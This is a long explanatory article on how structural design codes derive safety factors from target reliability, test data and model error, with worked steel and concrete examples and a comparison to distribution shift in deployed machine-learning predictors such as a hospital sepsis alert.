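# How structural design codes set safety margins for model error, and what AI deployment could borrow

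## What a design code asks of an engineer and where predictions go wrong

A structural design code is a published set of rules, usually with the force of law, that sets the loads a building or bridge must carry and how engineers calculate its strength. Engineers depend on these rules because they seldom get to test what they build. Bruce Ellingwood notes in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history from the US standards institute NIST, that civil structures are too large and too nearly unique for that. Their safety therefore depends on calculation, and every calculation models reality with some error. Code writers use numerical safety factors to allow for the errors they know about.

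People who deploy machine-learning systems have a related problem. They measure a predictor's errors on past cases and then let others rely on it for new ones. Structural engineers have spent decades working out how much safety margin a given amount of error requires, so we can ask which parts of their method would also work for machine learning.

### Load, resistance and limit states in one beam

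A load is a force on a structure. Engineers separate dead load (the weight of the structure and whatever stays fixed to it) from live load (people, furniture, stored goods) and from the loads caused by wind, snow and earthquakes. Resistance is a member's strength against load. A limit state is a condition, such as collapse or excessive sag, beyond which the structure is no longer fit for use.

The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2023), which publishes the US steel specification, works through a suitable beam in its design examples for students. The beam spans 35 feet between two end supports and carries 0.45 kips of dead load and 0.75 kips of live load per foot (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). The load's bending effect, or moment, is greatest at the middle of the beam, where it equals wL²/8 for a load w per foot and a span L. For the total load of 1.20 kips per foot, this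 moment is 184 kip-feet.

The chosen beam is an I-shaped section about 18 inches deep, rolled from steel that yields at 50 kips per square inch. Its bending strength is the yield stress times a number that depends only on the cross-section, here 101 cubic inches, which gives 421 kip-feet. This is the nominal resistance, Rn, the strength the code formula gives before any safety factor. By this calculation, the beam is more than twice as strong as it needs to be.

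That figure holds for one limit state, yielding, and assumes the beam is braced along its whole length. If it is braced only at its ends and midpoint, it buckles sideways before the steel yields fully, and the nominal resistance drops to 320 kip-feet. AISC's example also limits sag under live load to 1/360 of the span, or 1.17 inches. This requires a moment of inertia, a measure of the cross-section's stiffness, of at least 746 in.⁴, and the beam has 800. The sag limit, with about 7% to spare, is the tightest check on this beam, even though it doesn't concern collapse.

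### From one safety factor to several

Until the 1960s engineers handled all uncertainty with a single number. In allowable stress design, as Ellingwood describes it in the NIST history, they calculated the stress in a member assuming it behaved elastically, and kept that stress below a fraction of the stress at failure. A typical limit was 60% of yield, a safety factor of 5/3. The elastic stress in the AISC beam is about 25 kips per square inch, below the limit of 30, so the beam passes. But nobody knew what risk of failure a factor of 5/3 implied. The people who wrote the standard had made a value judgement based on past experience. Ellingwood grants that this works well enough while technology changes slowly and engineers have time to learn from their mistakes.

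A single factor also treats unlike things alike. Engineers can estimate the weight of a concrete floor fairly well from its volume, while the contents of the room above it may change every year. The present American format, load and resistance factor design, splits the margin up:

φRn ≥ Σ γi·Qi

The left side multiplies the nominal resistance by the resistance factor φ, which is usually below 1. The right side multiplies each load effect Qi by its own load factor γi, usually above 1, and sums the results. For the beam, 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the live load gives 1.74 kips per foot and a required strength of 266 kip-feet. The resistance factor for yielding in bending is 0.90, which reduces the beam's nominal 421 kip-feet to 379. The beam passes because this is more than the required strength.

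Safety factors vary partly because some loads and strengths are more uncertain than others. *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings* (Pinkham and Hansell, 1978) explains that dead load gets the smaller load factor because engineers usually know its size and position better, and that limit states with more variable resistance get lower values of the resistance factor φ. A table in *Determination of Allowable Strength Design Safety Factors in the 2005 AISC Specification* (Duncan, Fenves and Iwankiw, 2006) gives φ in the 2005 steel specification as 0.90 for a beam that yields, 0.75 for a tension member that tears apart and 0.60 for concrete that crushes under a column base. The factors also reflect how bad the failure would be, through a target for the reliability index, which measures the distance between expected strength and expected load.

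The old format is still in use, but its single factor is now derived from the new format's factors. When live load is three times dead load, the two load factors average out to 1.5, and Duncan and colleagues show that dividing 1.5 by φ gives the equivalent single factor. For φ = 0.90 the result is 1.67, which is again 5/3. This match is at least partly by design, since the new factors in the 1986 specification were tuned to match the 1978 factor at exactly that load ratio. At other ratios the two methods differ. The new format requires an overall factor of nearly 1.78 when almost all the load is live, and about 1.61 for the example beam.

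European codes use the same idea with different bookkeeping. Engineers multiply loads by partial factors γ and divide strength by another partial factor, where Americans multiply strength by φ. The usual load factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable ones, as Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode: Basis of structural and geotechnical design’*, sets out. Put the American beam's loads through them and the total is 1.73 kips per foot, against 1.74. (The two systems define their nominal loads differently, so the match says little about whether they are equally safe.)

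### Four sources of error

The strength that a beam turns out to have differs from the calculated one for three reasons. The steel may be stronger or weaker than its specified grade, the mill may have rolled the section slightly thick or thin, and the formula may be wrong about how beams fail. Theodore Galambos's *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981) writes actual strength as the nominal resistance times three random ratios, one for each:

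R = Rn × P × M × F

M is the ratio of actual to specified yield stress, F is the ratio of the section property's actual value to its handbook value, and P is the ratio of tested to predicted strength. P measures the formula's own error, which engineers call the professional factor and which is called model error here.

Two numbers describe each ratio. Bias is the ratio's average, and a bias above 1 means the formula is conservative on average. The coefficient of variation, V, measures scatter and is the standard deviation divided by the average. Five invented beam tests illustrate both.

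| Beam | Predicted strength | Measured strength | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 108 | 1.08 |
| B | 150 | 141 | 0.94 |
| C | 200 | 224 | 1.12 |
| D | 250 | 265 | 1.06 |
| E | 300 | 330 | 1.10 |

The ratios average 1.06, so the formula underestimates strength by about 6% on average. Their standard deviation is 0.07, and V also rounds to 0.07. Beam B is still weaker than predicted. An engineer who knows the bias can correct for it by multiplying each prediction by 1.06. No such correction exists for scatter, because nobody knows in advance which beams will be weaker than predicted, so the only protection against it is a safety margin.

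The invented numbers match the real ones. For compact steel beams, the ordinary kind that can yield fully before any part buckles, Galambos gives P a mean of 1.06 and a V of 0.07, based on 41 tests. M has a mean of 1.05 and a V of 0.10, and F has a mean of 1.00 and a V of 0.05. Multiplying the means shows that the average real beam is about 11% stronger than its nominal resistance. The combined V is the square root of the sum of the squares of the three Vs, or 0.13. For the AISC beam, these figures imply an average strength of about 469 kip-feet with a standard deviation near 62, so the design value of 379 is roughly one and a half standard deviations below average. More than half of the variance comes from the steel and only about a quarter from the formula. Engineers understand steel beams in bending very well, and a formula with a weaker basis would contribute more of the variance.

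Loads are the fourth source. The surveys that Pinkham and Hansell cite found an average load of 12 pounds per square foot on office floors at any given moment, about a quarter of what the code specified. The specified load has to cover rarer events, such as furniture stacked in one corner during remodelling. Engineers also make errors when they calculate load effects from loads, because they analyse a three-dimensional building as a set of flat frames and treat its joints as perfectly hinged or perfectly rigid, when real joints are neither. The 1978 proposal included a separate factor of 1.1 for these errors.

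The list does not include "gross human errors", for which the Eurocode text that Formichi quotes makes no allowance. Safety margins are not calculated to cover a designer who misplaces a decimal point or a contractor who leaves out the bolts. Codes leave such mistakes to checking and inspection.

### Who writes the codes

In the United States, the rules come in layers, from private bodies that work by consensus. ASCE, the American Society of Civil Engineers, publishes the load standard, ASCE 7. Ellingwood, Galambos and two colleagues worked out its load factors in the summer of 1979 as a common set for steel, concrete, timber and masonry, and the standard adopted them in 1982. AISC publishes the rules for steel strength. The International Building Code incorporates the steel rules by reference, as Modern Steel Construction's *The IBC and AISC 303 Code of Standard Practice* explains for the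 2024 edition. The International Building Code is itself a model code, which becomes a requirement when a state or city passes a law or ordinance adopting a particular edition, with or without local changes, as Misty Guard writes in the trade column *Guard on Compliance*.

The model code is updated every three years, according to Building Enclosure's *The International Codes Development Process is Changing to Continue Building Code Modernization* (2023). The latest round covered more than 2,300 proposed changes across the whole family of codes, according to the International Code Council's *2024-2026 Group A and B Final Action Results Now Available* (2026). About 500 committee members took part, and government representatives cast the final votes. ASCE updates the load standard less often and has been taking proposals for a 2028 edition to replace the 2022 one.

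Europe revises its codes even more slowly. Work on the Eurocodes began in 1975, and the first generation was complete in 2007, according to *Overview of the second-generation Eurocodes* (Denton, 2025). The second generation will replace it on 30 March 2028, when the first is formally withdrawn, according to Ireland's standards body (NSAI, 2026). Thousands of experts contribute, and the committee in charge made more than 480 formal decisions in eleven years, over 98% of them unanimously. All countries share the same rules, but each sets its own safety levels and climate data in a national annex (BSI, *Eurocodes from European ambition to the next generation of structural standards*). Some of the slowness is deliberate, since one of the drafting principles Denton lists is that new material must have proved itself through "sufficient practical experience".

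### Learned models and distribution shift

A learned model is a predictor fitted to data instead of derived from theory. Its developers collect past cases, each with inputs X and an outcome Y, and adjust the model until it predicts the outcomes well. They then test it on cases they held back. The measured error is a fair guide to future error as long as future cases resemble the tested ones.

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y in training and in use. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) gives the usual names for its two basic forms: covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relationship to the outcomes stays the same, and concept shift, where that relationship changes but the inputs stay the same.

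The mix of inputs and their relationship to outcomes can change at the same time, and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the total change in average error into a part for each. Suppose a model errs on 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, and that four cases in five are easy. Its average error is 8%. If hard cases grow to half of the total, the average rises to 12.5%, even though the model is as good on each kind of case as before. If the relationship then changes too, so that the model errs on 30% of hard cases, the average reaches 17.5%. The changed mix accounts for 4.5 points of the increase and the changed relationship for 5. This split requires the old and new inputs to overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a changed relationship is ill-defined where new inputs fall outside the old range, because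 there is no old relationship there to compare with.

A hospital alarm shows both forms. Epic Systems, a supplier of medical-records software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals use it, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43% while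 the number of patients fell by 35%.

Part of this was a change in inputs, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) also point to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis once the new virus was in the wards. The alert counts cannot confirm that second change, because a fixed model's alerts depend only on its inputs. A jump in alerts shows that the inputs changed, but not whether the alerts were right. Checking that requires comparing the alerts with patients' outcomes, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

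Errors also change over time in structural engineering. *Updating Standard Shape Material Properties Database for Design and Reliability* reports that the resistance factors in the 1999 steel specification rested largely on tests from the 1960s and 1970s of one grade of steel, and that steelmaking has changed since. Newer data raised the calculated reliability index of a braced beam from 2.5 to 2.6 or 2.8, depending on the assumptions, and φ for such a beam is still 0.90. That change was toward safety and took decades, and any laboratory can measure the steel's strength again by pulling a sample apart. The sepsis model's inputs, by contrast, changed within three weeks, and nobody could have told from the alerts alone whether its accuracy had risen or fallen. A safety factor covers errors that somebody has measured, which leaves the question of what to do when those errors change.

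## How safety factors are set from a target reliability

To set factors such as 0.90, 1.2 and 1.6, code writers decide how reliable a structure should be, describe strengths and loads by their averages and scatter, and solve for factors that give designs of about that reliability. Engineers who use the code never see this calculation. It is based on one number, the reliability index β, which can be derived in a few lines.

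### The reliability index

Let R be a beam's actual strength and Q the largest load effect on it over a set period, which is 50 years in the American work. Both are uncertain, and the beam fails if R is less than Q. "Failure" here means reaching a limit state, which for a steel beam is full yielding and does not necessarily cause collapse.

Suppose that R and Q are independent and lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the normal bell curve. The beam fails when ln(R/Q) is below zero. Since ln(R/Q) is ln R minus ln Q, and the difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, ln(R/Q) follows a bell curve too. Its average is close to ln(R̄/Q̄), where the bars stand for averages. Its standard deviation is close to √(VR² + VQ²), because the standard deviation of a logarithm nearly equals the coefficient of variation of the quantity itself as long as the scatter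 is modest (V below about 0.30). Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

β = ln(R̄/Q̄) / √(VR² + VQ²)

β is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A β of 2 means a probability of 1 in 44, a β of 3 means 1 in 740, and a β of 4 means about 1 in 32,000.

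### A steel beam worked through

Consider a simply supported steel beam whose nominal live load is three times its dead load and which is just strong enough to pass the American check. The inputs come from *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, the 1980 National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) study behind the American load factors. For this kind of beam, the ratio of tested to predicted strength averages 1.02 with a V of 0.06. Once scatter in the steel and section size is included, average strength is 1.07 times nominal and VR is 0.13. The figure of 1.11 in the previous section came from tests of continuous beams, which exceed their predicted strength by slightly more. Dead load averages 1.05 times its nominal value with a V of 0.10. The largest live load in 50 years averages 1.00 times its nominal value with a V of 0.25.

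| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factored load | 1.2 × 1 + 1.6 × 3 | 6.00 |
| Nominal resistance that just passes | 6.00 ÷ 0.90 | 6.67 |
| Average strength, R̄ | 1.07 × 6.67 | 7.13 |
| Average load, Q̄ | 1.05 × 1 + 1.00 × 3 | 4.05 |
| Standard deviation of load | √((0.10 × 1.05)² + (0.25 × 3)²) | 0.757 |
| VQ | 0.757 ÷ 4.05 | 0.187 |
| β | ln(7.13 ÷ 4.05) ÷ √(0.13² + 0.187²) | 2.49 |

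A β of about 2.5 means a calculated failure probability of roughly 1 in 160 over 50 years. *Updating Standard Shape Material Properties Database for Design and Reliability* gives 2.52 for the same beam, using slightly different live-load figures.

About two thirds of the variance under the square root comes from the live load and a third from the beam's strength. Error in the bending formula contributes only about 7% of the total, so a perfect formula would raise β only from 2.5 to 2.6. Lowering φ from 0.90 to 0.80 has a larger effect. It makes the beam an eighth stronger, which raises β to 3.0 and cuts the calculated probability of failure almost fivefold.

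By the same arithmetic, the old single factor of 5/3 matches the new factors only at this load ratio. Splitting it up let engineers vary the overall margin with the load ratio.

| Live load ÷ dead load | β with single factor 5/3 | β with 1.2, 1.6 and φ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

Under the old rule, a beam that carried mostly the weight of its own floor (dead load) was far safer than one that carried mostly people and furniture, although nobody had chosen that difference. The new factors make safety more even, for this beam mainly by requiring less strength where the dead load dominates.

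### The first-order reliability method

The formula for β covers one strength and one load, both lognormal. Many limit states involve more variables, with distributions of different shapes. Engineers first handled these by approximating the limit state as a straight line around the average values, but β then depended on how they wrote the limit state. The National Bureau of Standards study shows this with a steel beam under a known bending moment. For the same beam and the same failure, β is 3.97 if the engineer compares moments and 4.28 if the engineer divides through by the section modulus and compares stresses.

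The first-order reliability method removes this ambiguity. It measures every variable in standard deviations from its average, so the average case lies at the origin of a graph. The combinations of values at which the beam just fails form a line or surface on that graph, and β is the shortest distance from the origin to that line or surface. The nearest point, called the checking point or design point, is roughly the most likely combination of values at which the beam fails. "First-order" means that the method treats the surface as flat at that point.

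The analyst also replaces each variable that doesn't follow a bell curve with the bell curve that matches its probability and density at the checking point. This moves the checking point, so the analyst repeats the calculation until the point settles, normally within five rounds. For the steel beam above, β settles at 5.14. At the checking point, the steel yields at 24.2 kips per square inch, compared with an average of 38, and the section modulus is 47.1 cubic inches, compared with an average of 54.

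The direction from the origin to the checking point gives each variable a sensitivity factor, α. The squares of these factors add up to one, and each square is that variable's share of the uncertainty that matters for failure. In this example α is 0.87 for yield stress and 0.50 for the section modulus, so about three quarters of that uncertainty comes from yield stress.

Each safety factor is the checking-point value of a variable divided by its nominal value. In the beam worked through earlier, α is 0.57 for strength and 0.82 for load, and the most likely failure occurs when strength is 83% of its average and load is 146%. Dividing these strength and load values by their nominal values gives safety factors of 0.89 and 1.48. The code uses 0.90 for strength and, at this load ratio, an overall factor of 1.5 for load.

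A resistance factor depends on the load as well as the material, because α for strength changes with how much the load varies. In the lecture notes *Calibration*, Köhler (2020) works through a tension rod with a V of 0.10 for strength and 0.34 for load. To find the design strength that gives a β of 3.8, he has to solve the whole problem, including the load. The Eurocodes avoid this by fixing standard values of α in advance. The American team found that the link between load and resistance factors was weak enough to ignore, so they could choose load factors that apply to every material and leave φ to the steel, concrete and timber committees.

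### What the 1980 study took from existing buildings

By the late 1970s, several of those committees were separately moving towards probability-based rules. Ellingwood recalls in the NIST history that this threatened to produce incompatible load rules for buildings that mix materials. His partners in the 1979 work on a common set of load rules were Galambos, who worked on steel; James MacGregor, who worked on concrete; and Allin Cornell, who had proposed one of the early probability-based codes.

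They took their load statistics mainly from the subcommittees responsible for each load, and their strength statistics from published tests of steel, aluminium, concrete, masonry and glued timber. They left out models they considered developmental or speculative. Where data were scarce, they estimated scatter from the range in which experienced people expected about 95% of values to fall, so the resulting V is based partly on measurement and partly on opinion.

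With these inputs they calculated β for members designed to the rules then in force, across many load ratios, floor areas and materials. β varied widely.

| Member designed to the rules of 1979 | β |
|---|---|
| Brick wall in compression, inspected workmanship | 7.4 |
| The same wall, uninspected | 4.7 |
| Concrete beam in bending, dead and live load | 2.8 |
| Steel beam in bending, dead and live load | 2.5 |
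| Concrete beam in shear, minimum shear reinforcement | 2.0 |
| Steel beam under earthquake load, Boston | 2.0 |
| Steel beam under earthquake load, Los Angeles | 1.5 |

The team then took typical values from these results as its targets: 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind is included, and 1.75 for earthquakes. It justified these targets by saying that the profession considered common existing designs satisfactory and that codes should change cautiously, not by arguing that 1 in 740 is an acceptable risk.

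The targets were lower for wind and earthquake than for ordinary floor loads. By calculation, a structure designed to the earthquake target is about 30 times as likely to reach its limit state as one designed to the floor-load target. The team suggested that the difference might be only apparent, because the calculation ignored the cladding and neighbouring members that help to carry wind. The options they listed for the profession included raising the wind and earthquake loads and explaining why less safety was appropriate. They left the choice to a "profession-wide debate" and kept the existing levels.

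The steel committee also stayed close to past practice. According to the 1980 charts, a typical steel beam needed a φ of about 0.80 to reach a β of 3.0. Galambos's draft value in *Load and Resistance Factor Design* was 0.85. The specification used 0.90, which gives a β of about 2.5 and matches the old safety factor of 5/3, so the value judgement behind the old factor carried over nearly unchanged.

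Setting the target to match the reliability of old designs makes sense. If the assumed distributions are wrong, the same errors affect both old and new designs, so much of the error cancels in the comparison. The old designs have also stood for decades under real loads, which is evidence that a probability model alone cannot provide. But this method works only while new structures resemble the old ones. A good record also shows at most that margins were large enough. They may have been larger than necessary, and the record provides little evidence about hazards so rare that most buildings have never been exposed to them.

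### Calibration as an optimisation problem

Even with a target chosen, no fixed set of factors reaches it in every design. Calibration is the search for the set that misses by least overall. The National Bureau of Standards team chose its factors to minimise

I = Σ pᵢ (Rᵢ* − Rᵢ)²

Each i is a design scenario, such as a steel beam with live load twice its dead load. Rᵢ* is the nominal strength that would meet the target reliability exactly, and Rᵢ is the strength that the proposed factors would require. The weight pᵢ reflects how common the scenario is. For steel, the team gave 35% of the weighting to designs with live load twice the dead load and only 3% to designs with live load five times the dead load. Because concrete is heavier, nearly half of its weighting went to designs with live load half the dead load. The team had little data for these estimates, but found that the answer depended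 more on the range of load ratios they included than on the weights within it.

Squaring the difference penalises a beam that is too weak as much as one that is too strong by the same amount. The team knew they could have penalised weak designs more heavily, or minimised the total cost of a building over its life, but they thought a simple function was best for a first attempt. Equal penalties are odd if taken literally, since a collapse is worse than extra steel, but the choice of target already includes most of the judgement about safety.

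*On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024), a Munich doctoral thesis, describes the usual current version, which minimises the squared difference between each scenario's β and the target β. Code writers can also work directly with failure probabilities, which gives weak designs more influence. Suppose half of all designs have a β of 2.5 and half have 3.5. The average β is 3.0, but the average failure probability corresponds to a β of only 2.7, because the weaker half accounts for nearly all the failures. Teichgräber finds that the choice makes little difference to the final factors, as long as code writers define the target and measure the result in the same way.

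The American team set its load factors partly by optimisation and partly by judgement. The calculated optimum for the dead load factor was about 1.10, but the team doubted that engineers would accept one so low and fixed it at 1.2. The best live load factor was then 2.10 for steel beams, 1.83 for concrete beams with the stronger grade of reinforcement, and as high as 4.10 for some brick walls. The team wanted a single factor for every material, and for snow as well. Both 1.6 and 1.7 kept φ for steel and concrete beams in a convenient range, and the team chose 1.6 because it gave the material committees slightly more flexibility.

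### Targets and consequences

The first-generation Eurocode, EN 1990:2002, bases its recommended targets on the consequences of failure. Köhler gives the minimum β over 50 years as 3.8 for the middle of three classes, which covers ordinary buildings, and 4.3 for the class with the most severe consequences. The American targets of 1980 depend on the type of load instead.

| Target | β over 50 years | Calculated probability of failure |
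|---|---|---|
| Eurocode, highest consequence class | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Eurocode, ordinary buildings | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| American, dead load with live load or snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| American, with wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| American, with earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

The reference period matters when comparing values of β. If the risk is the same and independent each year, a β of 3.8 over 50 years is equivalent to a β of about 4.7 over one year.

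American code writers accounted for the consequences of failure by setting different target values of β for different structural parts. Connections such as bolts and welds, which had traditionally been given larger safety factors, got a β of 4 or more. Because connections are cheap to strengthen and their failure can be very serious, an earlier proposal for steel had set their target failure probability two and a half orders of magnitude below that of members. The National Bureau of Standards team described that figure as arbitrary. In its examples for concrete, the team used a β of 3.0 for members that bend visibly before they fail and 3.5 for those that break with little warning.

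A fuller approach would compare the cost of more safety with the harm it prevents. The Eurocode text lists the expense of reducing risk and the public's aversion to failure among the factors that should influence reliability, but Köhler notes that its classes formally reflect only the consequences of failure. Including cost could change the target considerably, because making a new beam stronger mostly means buying more steel, while strengthening one in an occupied building may mean taking part of the building down. Teichgräber therefore considers a slightly lower target justified for existing structures.

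### Why the probabilities are notional

Each β depends on the distributions, load definitions and formulas behind it, so the result that ordinary European buildings are, on paper, nearly 20 times less likely to fail than American ones under floor loads should not be taken literally. The American team called its probabilities "notional", meaning that they are useful at best for comparing designs analysed in the same way.

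One reason is that failures happen in the tails of the distributions, where there is hardly any data. For the beam with a β of 2.5, assuming normal instead of lognormal distributions raises β only to 2.6, but the choice matters far more when β is high. In the Bureau's example of a steel beam under a known moment, the formula for normal variables gives 3.97 and the one for lognormal variables gives 5.25. Those values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 13 million, and an engineer could not tell from a few dozen tests which is closer.

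The calculation also treats each member alone. In a real floor, beams share load, and a beam that yields can pass load to its neighbours. In other structures, one broken member brings down the rest, which makes the whole less reliable than its parts. The probabilities leave out human error too, though Galambos attributes actual structural failures to errors and omissions.

A rough check suggests that the beam's 1 in 160 is too high to be a real failure rate. At that rate, an office building with 160 such beams would average one beam reaching its limit state every 50 years, yet Ellingwood's NIST history describes failures of any kind as rare. The analysis must be leaving out some strength, and *Updating Standard Shape Material Properties Database for Design and Reliability* points to two likely sources. Steel hardens as it stretches, so the average ratio of tested to predicted strength may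 be nearer 1.10 than 1.02, which would raise β by about 0.3. Designers also have to round up to a size that mills roll, which makes the average beam as much as 5% stronger than required. That 5% accounts for the difference between the two values of β given earlier for newer steel, 2.6 and 2.8.

### Hidden safety

Engineers call such unstated reserves hidden safety. Teichgräber defines it by comparing two failure probabilities for the same design. One uses the code's own assumptions, including their caution and model error, and the other uses only the real physical variation in loads and materials. Hidden safety causes no trouble while everybody designs with the code's standard formulas, but it becomes a problem when somebody replaces one of them with a better one.

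Replacing a conservative load formula with a more accurate one has two opposite effects. It removes the old formula's overestimate of load, which lowers reliability, and it reduces scatter, which raises reliability. Either effect can be larger, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that real loads average 0.80 of what the old formula predicts, and that with either formula the code makes average strength 1.8 times the predicted load, with a VR of 0.13. The new formula is right on average and leaves the load with a V of 0.10, which gives a β of 3.6. If V was 0.20 under the old formula, β was 3.4, so the new formula makes structures safer. If V was 0.15, β was 4.1, so the new formula makes them less safe.

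Teichgräber's main example is the wind load in the Eurocode, which multiplies together values for wind pressure, terrain, the shape of the building and its response to gusts. He estimates that the true values average 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 times those in the code. Records from 265 German weather stations support the figure for wind pressure, and wind measurements on a model tall building broadly support the one for shape. For terrain and gust response, he found no data and relied on earlier published estimates. He calculated that if designers instead used long-term wind records from the site and wind-tunnel tests, the required size of members would fall to 62% of the Eurocode value on average across a mix of materials. The figure depends on those estimates and on his assumption that these methods are right on average, but a cut of that size would clearly remove a large reserve.

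That reserve may be making up for a low safety margin elsewhere in the code. The American study found low values of β for wind and earthquake, and gave as one possible explanation that simplified calculations overestimate those loads. If so, the caution in the load calculation makes the low β tolerable, and a committee that corrected the loads but left the factors alone would make buildings less safe. Safety margin can be lost in the same way when engineers reassess an old bridge. If it fails the standard check, they often try a more detailed model, and some bridges then pass because the detailed model leaves out the caution built into the standard one.

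Teichgräber proposes recalibrating the code whenever a better model is adopted. To return average reliability across a representative set of structures to its target, code writers can add another partial factor or take the design load from a different point in its distribution. He sets the target at the average reliability of structures designed to the existing code.

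## How the error of a formula is measured and charged for

The calibration just described needs two numbers for every strength formula, its bias and its scatter, and engineers take both from laboratory tests. They gather records of members loaded until they failed and divide each measured strength by the formula's prediction, as in the earlier table of five invented beams. They have to use judgement to choose which tests to count and to decide how much margin to add when there are only a few.

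### Which tests count

The prediction for each test must use the dimensions and material strength measured on that specimen. If the analyst used the specified values instead, a beam of unusually strong steel would make the formula look cautious, and the calibration would count variation in the steel twice, once in M and again in P. The specimen must also have failed in the way the formula describes. Nadolski and Sykora (2014), in *Uncertainty in Resistance Models for Steel Members*, give the example of a shear study, which must leave out any beam that failed in bending. They add that the estimate holds only for the range of sizes and materials tested.

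The ratios also contain errors that don't come from the formula. Gauges are inexact, supports add friction, and the analyst may have to guess unmeasured details such as the stresses that rolling leaves in the steel. Nadolski and Sykora collected results for steel beams in bending. In a test programme designed to keep these errors small, 12 fully braced beams gave a V of 0.023. Canadian results gathered over 80 years, with rolled and welded beams mixed together, gave 0.11. The first figure probably understates the error on a building site, where nobody controls the supports so carefully, and the second probably includes some poor testing.

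Analysts usually fit a lognormal distribution to the ratios because it cannot go below zero and because a product of lognormal quantities is itself lognormal, which suits a strength written as Rn × P × M × F. They should then check the ratios against each input, because using V assumes that the formula's error is random. If a formula is cautious for short columns and unsafe for long ones, an engineer could predict much of its error from the column's length. Nadolski and Sykora therefore accept a formula as a good description of strength only if V is small or the error does not depend on the inputs.

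### Two formulas for shear in concrete

A concrete slab that contains only lengthwise steel bars can fail in shear, when a sloping crack runs through it near a support. The failure is sudden, and engineers understand it less well than bending. In *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas*, Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang (2022) measured the error of two formulas for shear strength by applying them to 744 tests from a database that a joint American and German committee had compiled. The formula in Eurocode 2, the European code for concrete, is a curve fitted to tests, and its units do not balance. The other comes from the Model Code 2010 of the International Federation for Structural Concrete (fib) and accounts for how far the member stretches and the size of the stones in the concrete.

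| | Eurocode 2 | fib Model Code 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| V | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Share of the variation in test strengths explained | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Partial factor needed to reach the target | 1.53 | 1.36 |

The Model Code formula is further off on average, but that bias is easy to correct. Before looking for a safety factor, Slobbe and colleagues scaled each formula so that about 5% of real slabs would be weaker than it predicts. They multiplied the Model Code predictions by 1.08 and the Eurocode predictions by 0.85. The Eurocode formula already underestimates strength on average, but they had to lower its predictions further because its errors vary so widely.

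They then searched for the partial factor that brings designs closest to the Eurocode's target for ordinary buildings, a β of 3.8 over 50 years. For the Eurocode formula, the search covered 15,120 combinations of slab depth, concrete, reinforcement and load. When each formula uses its own best factor, the Model Code formula gives design strengths about 13% higher on average for the same target reliability.

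Eurocode 2 as printed omits the 0.85 and uses a factor of 1.5. Without the 0.85, the factor would have to be 1.80 to meet the target, so slabs designed to the printed rule fall considerably short, provided that the 744 tests represent them. Slobbe and colleagues could not find a satisfactory explanation, partly because too little information survives about how committees arrived at the formula. The code uses the same 1.5 in most of its concrete formulas, for bending as well as shear, and committees made up for the weaker formulas by adjusting the coefficients inside them. A reader of the code cannot tell how much of the margin covers the concrete and how much covers the formula. Slobbe and colleagues show that two factors, 1.39 on concrete strength and 1.37 on the formula, would give the same safety as their single 1.53 and keep the two margins separate.

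In these calculations, the formula's own error generally makes up more than 90% of the uncertainty on the strength side. Concrete strength has a V of 0.15, but the Eurocode formula takes its cube root, which cuts the effect on shear strength to about 0.05. Squared, that is 0.0025, compared with a squared V of 0.057 for the formula's error. The slab's depth and the amount of steel in it add even less. For the rolled steel beam in the earlier sections, by contrast, most of the variance in strength came from the steel.

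The Model Code's factor of 1.36 is for ordinary concrete, with specified strengths of 20 and 40 megapascals (MPa). When Slobbe and colleagues added concretes of 60 and 80 MPa, the factor rose to 1.50 because of a step in the formula. From 70 MPa, the formula no longer includes the effect of the stones in keeping the crack rough, so the predicted strength of the slab drops abruptly. Concrete specified at 60 MPa averages about 78 MPa under the study's assumptions, because 95% of the concrete exceeds the specified value. The designer therefore calculates the slab's strength from a value below 70 MPa, before the drop, while the reliability analysis uses values above 70 MPa for most real slabs of that kind, and their β comes out too low. The scaling of the formula also fell, from 1.08 to 0.96. Since the same factor and scaling must apply to every slab, the two changes together would cut the design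 strength of all of them by nearly a fifth, including those of ordinary concrete. A committee would do better to smooth the step or limit the formula to ordinary concrete.

### Allowing for a small number of tests

Few products have 744 tests behind them, and the maker of a new steel wall stud may have four. The Steel Deck Institute's *North American Specification for the Design of Cold-Formed Steel Structural Members* (2024), which engineers know as AISI S100, covers thin steel sheet bent into shape without heating. It contains an equation that turns test results directly into a resistance factor, and researchers have also applied it to machine-learning predictors:

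φ = Cφ·(Mm·Fm·Pm)·exp(−β·√(VM² + VF² + CP·VP² + VQ²))

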